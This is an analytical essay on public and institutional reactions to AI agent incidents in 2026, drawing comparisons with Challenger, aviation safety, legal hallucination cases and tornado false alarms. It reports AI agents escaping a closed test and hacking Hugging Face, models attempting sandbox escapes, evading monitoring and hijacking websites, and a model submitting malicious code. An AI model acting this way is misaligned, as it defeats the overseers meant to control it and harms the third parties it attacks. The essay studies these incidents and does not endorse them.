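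The table is consistent with the idea that officials who blame the company tend to enforce existing law, while people who worry about the models ask for new limits on development. But the positions people held before July may explain much of what they said about the incidents afterwards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed broad regulation of AI tools since 2024, and holding companies responsible under existing law suits that position. Amodei runs a company that competes with OpenAI, and Sacks objected because he suspected that new rules would help established companies.

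### Limits of the before-and-after comparison

The incidents could test the effect of blame only if people had heard them explained by either misaligned strategies or poor supervision, but not both. Both explanations circulated together, as the conflicting headlines about OpenAI's August report showed, and OpenAI described both in the same documents. Most people who followed the story probably came across some version of each.

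Two other events made news while Politico, CBS, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC were polling or about to start. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards, Amodei, its chief executive, appealed for a slowdown. A respondent who told Quinnipiac that AI threatened human survival could have been thinking of the Hugging Face incident, Coxon's warning or Amodei's appeal.

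Even a perfectly measured change would be hard to interpret. Suppose half the public mainly heard that the models had gone wrong and became 6 points more likely to expect harm from AI, while the other half mainly heard that OpenAI had been careless and became 6 points less likely to expect it. The national average would not change. It would also stay the same if neither explanation had any effect, or if blaming the company lowered concern by 5 points everywhere while Anthropic's warnings raised it by 5.

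Quinnipiac's nearly flat result on harm and good is consistent with all three possibilities, so it isn't evidence that blaming deployers is harmless. If nobody had blamed OpenAI's management, concern about human survival in September might have been 80% rather than 73%. It might also have been lower than 73%, since anger at the company may have kept the story in the news for longer.

The polls also provide little evidence of how important AI became to voters. In The Argument's poll, conducted before the intrusion, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. By October, AI had become a prominent subject in the midterm election campaign. The incidents may have done more to make existing fears politically important than to create new ones, but Claims Journal links AI's prominence mainly to data centres and job losses.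 Pollsters would need to repeat The Argument's question about voters' priorities to measure any change.

Annenberg's panel includes 1,241 people whose opinions were recorded before OpenAI's disclosure. Researchers could interview them again, ask which explanation they remember, and compare how each person's views had changed. This would reveal opposite changes that cancel out in a national average. But nobody assigned these people to a news source, so those who remember a careless company may differ in politics or trust in business from those who remember a rogue AI. People's memories of what caused an event can also change to suit their opinions.

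The five-day gap between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's offers another possible comparison. A pollster who had interviewed people every day that month could compare answers from just before and just after OpenAI's disclosure, leaving little time for other events to affect them. But OpenAI's disclosure gave people a company to blame and also revealed that a leading laboratory's advanced model had escaped a closed test and carried out the attack. That news could have frightened people more than an attack by an unidentified agent did.

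## Whether repeated failures come to seem normal

The autumn polls measured opinion while break-ins by AI agents were still new. If such failures keep happening, people may react to them less, for three different reasons. An organisation can come to accept departures from its safety standards because none has yet ended in disaster, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. The public can become desensitized, reacting more weakly to each new event of the same kind. Or people can calm down with good reason, because they understand the risk better or because someone has reduced it.

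| | Who changes | What changes | What happens to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | People inside an organisation | They accept problems that would once have stopped work | It stays the same or grows |
| Desensitization | The public | Similar events attract less attention or feeling | It stays the same or grows |
| Justified calm | Anyone | They lower their estimate of the risk | It falls, or was smaller than people had thought |

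From outside, all three can look like the same silence.

### The Challenger launch decisions

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission blamed NASA's managers for launching despite warnings, and many people concluded that they had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, gives a different account, based on records in the US National Archives:

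1. Engineers expected no damage to the O-rings. When they first found some after a flight, they calculated that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed, and they accepted the damage.
2. That decision became a precedent. Engineers judged later damage partly by what they had already accepted, so the limit kept widening.
3. The warnings were hard to interpret. Several flights without damage might follow a bad one, which suggested that a repair had worked. The worst damage up to that point came after three very cold nights in January 1985, but the engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and did not expect such weather again. By mid-1985 the O-rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this regularity as a sign that they understood the problem.
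4. NASA's funding depended on frequent launches, and its engineering culture demanded numbers, so a worry without data could not stop a flight.
5. On the eve of the launch, 34 people discussed the forecast cold in a two-hour teleconference. Engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching, but most participants thought their analysis was flawed. The managers went ahead.

Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had followed every NASA launch rule, and that the engineers who objected the night before had recommended accepting the O-ring risk on earlier flights. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

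After the disaster, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible, and others retired early. It also began recording every anomaly to track trends. Yet in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a piece of insulating foam. Foam had struck shuttles for years without destroying one. In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that the commission had put too much blame on individual managers and too little on the budgets and schedules that shaped their choices. NASA had also failed to give its new safety office the independence the commission wanted.

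Blaming the people in charge left a deeper cause in place, which was how NASA and its political funders ran the shuttle programme. Vaughan's theory is therefore itself a kind of deployer explanation. It gives people who worry about deployer attribution a reason to distrust explanations that blame only one engineer with the wrong permissions, but no reason to prefer blaming the technology.

### AI agents and uncounted failures

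In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Companies let agents act on the output of language models, even though the models do not reliably follow instructions and attackers can hide commands in the text they read (prompt injection). Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies become less careful or stop having people check the work. Willison (2025) endorsed the argument and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines.

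Rehberger's evidence is weaker than Vaughan's. He points out that vendors sell agents while warning that those agents might compromise a customer's computer. This shows the vendors know about a risk and accept it, but not that they would have rejected it a few years earlier. Vaughan, by contrast, could follow the same group of engineers through years of formal decisions.

OpenAI's records from 2026 are more like NASA's. Staff let the rule-breaking runs continue in May and explained June's security alert as expected behaviour in the hacking test, much as NASA treated O-ring erosion as routine in 1985. However, OpenAI had loosened some of its rules on purpose, while NASA's engineers did not notice how far their standard had moved.

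Blaming deployers could speed up this process across a whole industry. If each company treats its failure as a local mistake, it corrects a setting and other companies learn nothing. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and an update raises each one's yearly chance of a serious failure from 1% to 2%. About 980 will have no failure that year, and the other 20 can each find a mistake of their own to correct. None of them could detect the change from its own experience. Someone who counted failures across all the companies would see about 20 instead of the usual 10. At the old rate, a count that high would occur by chance in only about one year in 300.

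But the harm in this example happens because nobody counts the failures. A register could list 20 companies as careless and still show that something about the agent had changed.

### Invented legal citations

Courts are an unusually good test because judges publish their decisions. Language models sometimes invent legal precedents, and lawyers and people representing themselves have cited them in court. In *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. He punished them mainly for defending the citations when challenged. Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" other lawyers, but he called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

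Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses cases where nobody noticed the invention. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

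Courts have generally held the person who filed the document responsible. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. These people use a chatbot rather than deploy one, but blaming them can have the same effect as blaming a deployer, because the failure is explained only by someone not checking the chatbot's answer.

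The penalties for lawyers vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course, and wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". In Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A law firm that deploys AI can avoid a penalty. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a court that spared a firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees, but made the lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee pay $2,500.

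New court rules also focus on filers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. It also cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering, still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. A careful lawyer could therefore have chosen a tool designed for legal research and still received a wrong answer.

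Attempts to hold a developer responsible are at an earlier stage. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a lawsuit that was still pending in October. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to dismiss her lawyers and try to reopen a claim she had settled. She then made more than 60 filings with its help, including one that cited a nonexistent case. Nippon wants $10.3 million from OpenAI and, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, an order barring the company from providing legal assistance in Illinois.

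OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Nippon answers that the maker of a tool is responsible for it. It also cites OpenAI's own description of its agents in the Hugging Face intrusion as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The Princeton researchers feared that talk of autonomous agents would help AI companies in court, but here the company's opponent relies on it. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product design, because OpenAI built a system that does not refuse to go beyond legal information into legal practice.

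Legislators have also shown some interest. When Nippon sued OpenAI, New York was considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

So far this fits the fear that blaming whoever used the AI leaves its developer alone, but the problem may be shrinking anyway. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. People had not stopped using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

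The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin may still find more decisions from the autumn. The database grew by 879 cases after 17 May, but the quarterly figures suggest courts issued only about 700 of those decisions after that date. The other 180 or so were probably older decisions that he found later. British figures were still rising. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 suspected or confirmed cases by 3 September, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 by 28 October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Errors may also be getting harder to spot. The lawyer in Brinsa's example cited real cases but attributed false quotations to them.

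Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". This looks more like justified calm than desensitization, because he has counted the cases and can see the trend. Blaming the filers did not prevent him from counting or stop developers from improving their models. Developers had a commercial reason to improve them, because a lawyer fined for citing an invented case will want a better tool. But customers are less likely to notice when a model oversteps its limits while completing their task, and so less likely to punish the developer.

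### The reply from aviation

Aviation history suggests that finding local causes can make a technology safer if people share what they find. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

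In 1976 NASA began running a national system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes confidentially. The aviation regulator pays for it but does not learn who reported, and it usually waives the penalty when someone promptly reports an accidental violation. Analysts look for recurring problems and warn the whole industry. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better aircraft, navigation and training also contributed, so the figures can't show how much of the drop came from shared reports.

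Counting how often a mistake happens can change how a single case is understood, as it did after a Gulfstream business jet crashed in 2014. The jet failed to take off because its pilots had left the flight controls locked. Schneier (2016) calls the accident "100% human error" in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*. Investigators found that the same two pilots had not done a complete check of the controls before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. They also criticised Gulfstream, because the lock should have prevented the pilots from applying enough power to attempt a take-off. A trade association then examined about 144,000 business flights and found that pilots had skipped some or all of the check on about 18% of them, which suggests that the crew was an extreme case of a common habit.

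This was possible because the investigators could examine the aircraft's design as well as the pilots' conduct, and because somebody had records from other operators. A company that blames an AI failure on the permissions it granted rarely provides either kind of evidence. The Columbia accident also shows that records are not enough. NASA had tracked its anomalies since Challenger, but its safety offices relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

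### Measurements of fading reactions

AIGG's *Creeping in* quotes the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who warned that the public would get used to what AI companies take from it. Weather research provides one of the clearest measurements of how people get used to something harmful.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, it compared the number of weather posts with that week's temperature, the 1981–1990 average and the temperatures of the previous 15 years.

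People commented more when the weather was unusually cold or unusually hot and humid. But after the same time of year had been unusually cold for more than five years, they no longer commented more than usual. Reactions to heat seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate was less certain. People appeared to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Moore and colleagues then applied this moving standard to high-emissions climate projections for the rest of the century. Temperatures would rise a great deal, yet on average 26% of years would still be cooler than people expected.

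The researchers also checked whether people had stopped talking about the weather because it no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures made it worse, even after five to ten years of exposure.

People could similarly comment less on AI incidents even if their worry stays steady or the harm continues. The speed of the change probably does not apply to AI incidents, because a heatwave affects people directly, while most people learn about a break-in from the news. The study also cannot show whether having someone to blame makes attention fade faster or slower, because nobody is to blame for a cold week.

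Data breaches resemble AI failures more closely, and writers on security often say that the public has "breach fatigue". A 2016 survey by the research organisation RAND found that only 11% of people notified of a breach stopped dealing with the company. In a 2021 study, Mayer, Zou and colleagues showed 413 people which breaches had exposed their data. The participants had not known about 74% of the breaches, and only 14% attributed the exposure to outside causes such as the company or the hackers. The rest tended to mention their own habits, such as using one email address for many accounts.

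These results show that people reacted weakly, but not that their reactions weakened over time. Many people may never have reacted strongly, and people who have not heard of a breach cannot be fatigued by it. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers would have to measure reactions to similar breaches over several years. The answers about blame are more directly useful because they show that people can overlook a company's part in a harm when their own part is easier to see.

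### Reactions to AI incidents in autumn 2026

On 26 September 2026, Axios published the largest count so far. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. Most had caused no known harm. Some attempts failed, and some took place in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

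The total is a poor measure of how often models misbehave, because the companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Mills cites Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks that it could not solve otherwise. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Ordinary work would presumably produce fewer, since most tasks do not require an escape.

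A large number of harmless incidents can have any of three effects. Staff who see thousands of failed escape attempts may start to treat them as routine, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring erosion. Readers may find the number too abstract to worry about. Companies may also learn which safeguards work, in which case some reassurance would be reasonable. To tell which is happening, outsiders would need to know how many incidents each safeguard stopped and how close the others came to causing harm.

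OpenAI's leaders showed little sign that week of accepting failures as routine. The company paused training of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Some of its staff, however, saw the Hugging Face intrusion as a one-off caused by unusual testing. Mills also spoke to executives and researchers elsewhere who doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour.

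Commentators also still seemed interested in the subject. On 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the incidents had intensified concern and that warnings of existential risk were increasingly reaching the wider public. A week later, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) listed several September disclosures, including Google's announcement that Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) treated the Axios count as an escalation and attacked the US government for its inaction. These writers follow AI closely, so they may be the last people to lose interest. The autumn polls found that the general public was still afraid, but they were taken only two or three months after the first disclosure.

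The press may have lost some interest in invented legal citations. Charlotin told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months of his database and that demand had since eased, although most of the cases came after that period. Or journalists may have needed to introduce the database only once.

Counts of news stories or web searches would measure attention to the agent incidents more directly, but a comparison of July with November would have to allow for differences between the events. The September disclosures differed from the Hugging Face intrusion. They included the leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website, and a reader could find either new. Moore and colleagues could compare the same temperature in places with different histories. The nearest equivalent for AI would be two break-ins of similar severity, many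 months apart, with the same kind of victim.

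## Whether warnings about AI failures wear out belief

People who still notice AI incidents may stop believing those who warn about them. In the cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, people respond less to warnings after earlier ones seemed false. If campaigners cite an incident as proof that AI models are dangerous, and a deployer's mistake later turns out to fully explain it, the public may ignore their next warning.

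A warning can seem false because the danger never existed, as in the fable, or because the danger was real but luck prevented the harm. For example, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, the maintainer refused it. Someone who heard only that no harm resulted could mistake the incident for a false alarm. People can also report a real incident but give the wrong cause, for instance by saying that a model rebelled when it had followed a badly written instruction.

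Someone who warns of an AI failure can lose some credibility if the warning was false, if luck prevented the harm, or if the warning named the wrong cause. A false warning is also a reason to expect less danger, but a lucky escape is not. If the warning named the wrong cause, the danger may lie somewhere else.

### False alarms about tornadoes

Most of the evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from weather warnings. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning forecasters could not confirm a tornado at the predicted place and time.

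Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turn out to be false) using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes would cause 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. This fits the idea that people ignore warnings after too many false ones, but Simmons and Sutter did not measure what people believed or did. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for reasons that their model missed.

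Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 south-eastern states. On average, about 87% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties had been false alarms, but respondents put the figure at 39%. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual false alarm rate, and the actual rate did not predict whether they had taken precautions after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken precautions. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% said they would second-guess it.

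These answers depend on people's memories and on predictions about their own behaviour. The actual false-alarm ratio was also high almost everywhere, and about 30% of respondents lived in a county where every recent warning had been false, which makes any effect of the ratio hard to detect. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 804 Americans by Trainor and colleagues, which found that people in counties with more false alarms took fewer precautions, even though they could not accurately judge how common false alarms were.

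In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) analysed the choices of 354 students who played the manager of a road company. The work later appeared in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). On each of 60 simulated nights, the student could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. LeClerc varied the false alarms by changing how high that chance had to be before a computer recommended salting.

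| Lowest chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salt | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, because students without it made the same choices just as often. Trust was lowest when false alarms were most common, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but compliance was lowest when they were rarest, perhaps because the computer had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

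Some students also saw the probability of freezing each night. With the computer set at 20%, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Reducing false alarms by moving the setting to 30% had no reliable effect. However, students with the most false alarms did worse on almost every measure, so Lim and colleagues oversimplify when they cite the experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect. The test was also fairly weak, because the share of false alarms varied only from 53% to 68% and the students were playing for a few dollars.

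### When false alarms cost trust

Repeated false alarms wore out trust in the dam-failure siren in Carnation, a small town in Washington State. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else had come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

The difference from tornado warnings may be partly that sheltering in a bathroom for half an hour is easier than leaving town. The reason for the false alarm may matter too. A storm that passes nearby shows that the forecasters had seen something dangerous, which a faulty siren does not. Some people in Trainor's survey counted a tornado that changed direction as a near miss rather than a false alarm. A good explanation afterwards could therefore preserve trust, although none of these studies tested that.

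People also consider what the person giving the warning has to gain. Few people would suspect the weather service of profiting from tornadoes, but *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful AI is. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes similar suspicions about OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion. Security expert Marcus Hutchins remarked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not a marketing team. However, most Americans in the Politico poll did not dismiss AI leaders' warnings as marketing.

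Distrust can also spread to people who never gave the warning. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on trust in science, argues that repeated promises of revolutions that never arrive leave people disappointed in science as a whole. But it adds that much of the loss of trust is limited to particular topics and follows political divisions. An exaggerated story about AI agents might therefore damage trust in AI safety researchers without affecting trust in other scientists.

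AI warnings also differ from weather warnings in how long they take to check. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, so everyone soon learns whether a tornado came, but nobody can check a warning about the next decade until much of it has passed. Jones (2026) already claims in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that none of the industry's alarms about lost jobs, extinction and loss of control has "come to pass". Jones wrote this in October, after OpenAI had lost control of its agents for several days, so the claim is at best true of the most extreme predictions. The piece was for Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns about the harms of AI, so disbelieving the companies' warnings had evidently not made Jones comfortable with AI.

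### The release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong one. Journalists turned this into a story about an AI "too dangerous" to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

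OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had built and published their own copy.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was right about the kind of danger, but GPT-2 itself did little known damage, and critics of AI warnings still cite the warning as a false alarm. People have since used language models for all the purposes OpenAI listed, mostly with later and better models. In 2024, for example, OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models, though the campaigns seemed to have gained little audience.

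The GPT-2 episode did not stop governments from taking later warnings seriously. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Caution also had a drawback, because Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Nobody seems to have measured trust in OpenAI's warnings before and after GPT-2, so it is unknown whether the episode made the public more sceptical.

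### Exaggerated accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion was real, so the argument about credibility is over how people described it. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collects some of the first coverage, including an Associated Press story that joked about *The Terminator*. After OpenAI published its technical report in August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read account of three successive "secret AI civilizations" inside the company.

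Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objections to Patel's description of agents as giddy with excitement and dying for their group. Seth said that agents have no feelings and were never alive, and that such language distracts from the lax safeguards that allowed the attack. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a related complaint in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She thinks talk of autonomous models suits OpenAI because it excuses the company's poor engineering while advertising its product.

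A commenter in an online discussion of AI warning shots argued that the AI safety community can make only so many alarming claims before people dismiss it as crying wolf, so it should demand stronger evidence before publicising an incident. The commenter added that people who think the danger is enormous have an incentive to treat ambiguous evidence as proof.

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) believes that panicked accounts have already done damage by repeating the industry's claims about how powerful its agents are. Higgins gives many examples of exaggeration, such as a congressman's reference to "kamikaze agents", but no evidence that anyone became less willing to believe warnings. Higgins also overcorrects by suggesting that the agents were coordinating as instructed and that "hacking" is the wrong word, although some of the agents had noted that the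 attack was probably unauthorised. Sceptics can also lose credibility if they explain an incident away and readers later learn what they left out.

Marcus rejected the story about civilisations but did not conclude that the agents were safe. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he called for new management at OpenAI and compared the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose maker faced accusations of ignoring a known fire risk. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he called on companies to withdraw their agents, as carmakers recall cars with defective brakes. But Marcus had been warning about AI for years, and blaming the company may do more to reassure people with weaker opinions.

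### Waiting for an incident without human error

People who want to publicise doubtful incidents can reply that every AI agent has a deployer who chose its permissions and supervision, so investigators will nearly always find a choice that someone could have made better. Campaigners who wait for an incident with no human error will probably never find one. The Chernobyl accident taught people about reactor design even though the plant's operators also made mistakes.

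Platformer columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that AI companies do not fully control their models and are responsible for what the models do. He thinks that replies such as "it's just marketing" or "it has no intentions" mainly give people an excuse to stop thinking about AI. His examples came from social media users who had argued with him, so they are weak evidence of how common this attitude is.

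In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) gives a more general reason for not waiting. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Emergency rooms investigate many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one can be fatal. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks we should treat a warning about human extinction the way an emergency room treats a possible heart attack.

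One objection is that anyone could then demand action by describing a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely. Price replies that many experts do not consider the risk from AI tiny. But their view only supports investigating the risk. A doctor can test every patient with chest pain without telling them all they are having a heart attack. Similarly, researchers can investigate every incident in which an agent breaks its limits without immediately telling the public that it proves a general danger.

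### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics also worry that talk of extinction reduces concern about existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, five about AI's immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none.

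The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A larger follow-up did not reproduce the drop. Participants still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

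Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget present harms. It is less useful on the cry-wolf effect, because no participant read a warning that later proved false, and each took part only once. The study also measured opinions rather than how legislators or journalists divide their time, which may be where the two subjects compete most.

People who ignore extinction warnings may still believe them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public action partly because people avoid thinking about death and see little connection to their own lives. The team tested messages on 1,063 people and favours subjects closer to daily life, such as jobs and mental health. Its members work for advocacy and communications groups and wrote before the 2026 incidents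 gave campaigners a more concrete story.

### Deciding whether to publicise an incident

Suppose a research group learns that an AI agent has broken into another company's computers after its deployer left an internet connection open. The group thinks there is a 20% chance that the incident shows a danger common to many agents. If it does, a public warning would prevent $10 million of damage. If it does not, the warning will make people trust the group less, and their weaker response to its later warnings will allow $4 million of extra damage.

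The expected benefit of a warning is 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. The expected cost is 80% of $4 million, or $3.2 million, so the group should not publicise the incident yet. More generally, a warning is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the chance that the danger is general, *L* is the loss avoided and *C* is the cost of losing future belief. So *p* must be greater than *C* / (*L* + *C*), which is about 29% here.

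The group could instead name the deployer's error in its warning. It could say that the agent got out through the open connection, that nobody yet knows whether other agents would attack in the same situation, and that it puts the chance at about 20%. If the deployer's error turns out to be the whole explanation, the group will already have told people about it, so the cost in trust might fall to $1 million. The warning would also be less alarming, so suppose it avoids only $8 million of damage.

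| | Warning that blames only the model | Warning that also names the deployer's error |
|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided if the danger is general | $10 million | $8 million |
| Later damage from lost trust if it is not | $4 million | $1 million |
| Expected benefit | $2 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected cost | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Net result | −$1.2 million | +$0.8 million |
| Lowest chance that justifies a warning | 29% | 11% |

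With these numbers, naming the deployer's error makes the warning worthwhile. The more alarming version, which leaves out that error, would do better only if the chance of a general danger were above 60%. That threshold assumes nobody would mind the omission, but a reader who later learned about the open connection might feel misled even if the danger was real.

Price's principle seems to favour publicising almost anything when the stakes are high enough and the cost of lost trust stays fixed. If a warning could avoid $1 billion of damage and that cost were $4 million, even a 0.4% chance would justify it. But high stakes are also a reason to protect credibility, because the group may need people to believe a later warning about an equally large danger. If the cost of lost trust also grew a hundredfold, to $400 million, the lowest chance that justified a warning would still be 29%.

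The group could also lose trust by staying quiet if the danger turned out to be general, much as LeClerc's students stopped following the advice of a computer that missed most of the freezing nights. If that loss of trust did another $2 million of damage, the benefit of the more alarming warning would rise to 20% of $12 million, or $2.4 million, which is still less than its expected cost.

The group may also be able to improve its 20% estimate before it decides by replaying the incident without the deployer's error, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. If the agent still attacked, the chance of a general danger would rise, and naming the error would no longer give critics an easy reason to dismiss the warning.

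The weakest part of the example is the drop in the cost of lost trust from $4 million to $1 million, because nobody has measured how much trust an AI warning preserves by admitting a deployer's mistake. LeClerc's experiment indirectly supports the drop, since students trusted the forecasts more when they saw the probabilities. But stating a low probability can also make people less likely to act. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above about 17%, yet students who saw a chance of roughly 17–23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A group that publishes a 20% estimate would therefore also have to explain why that chance is worth acting on.
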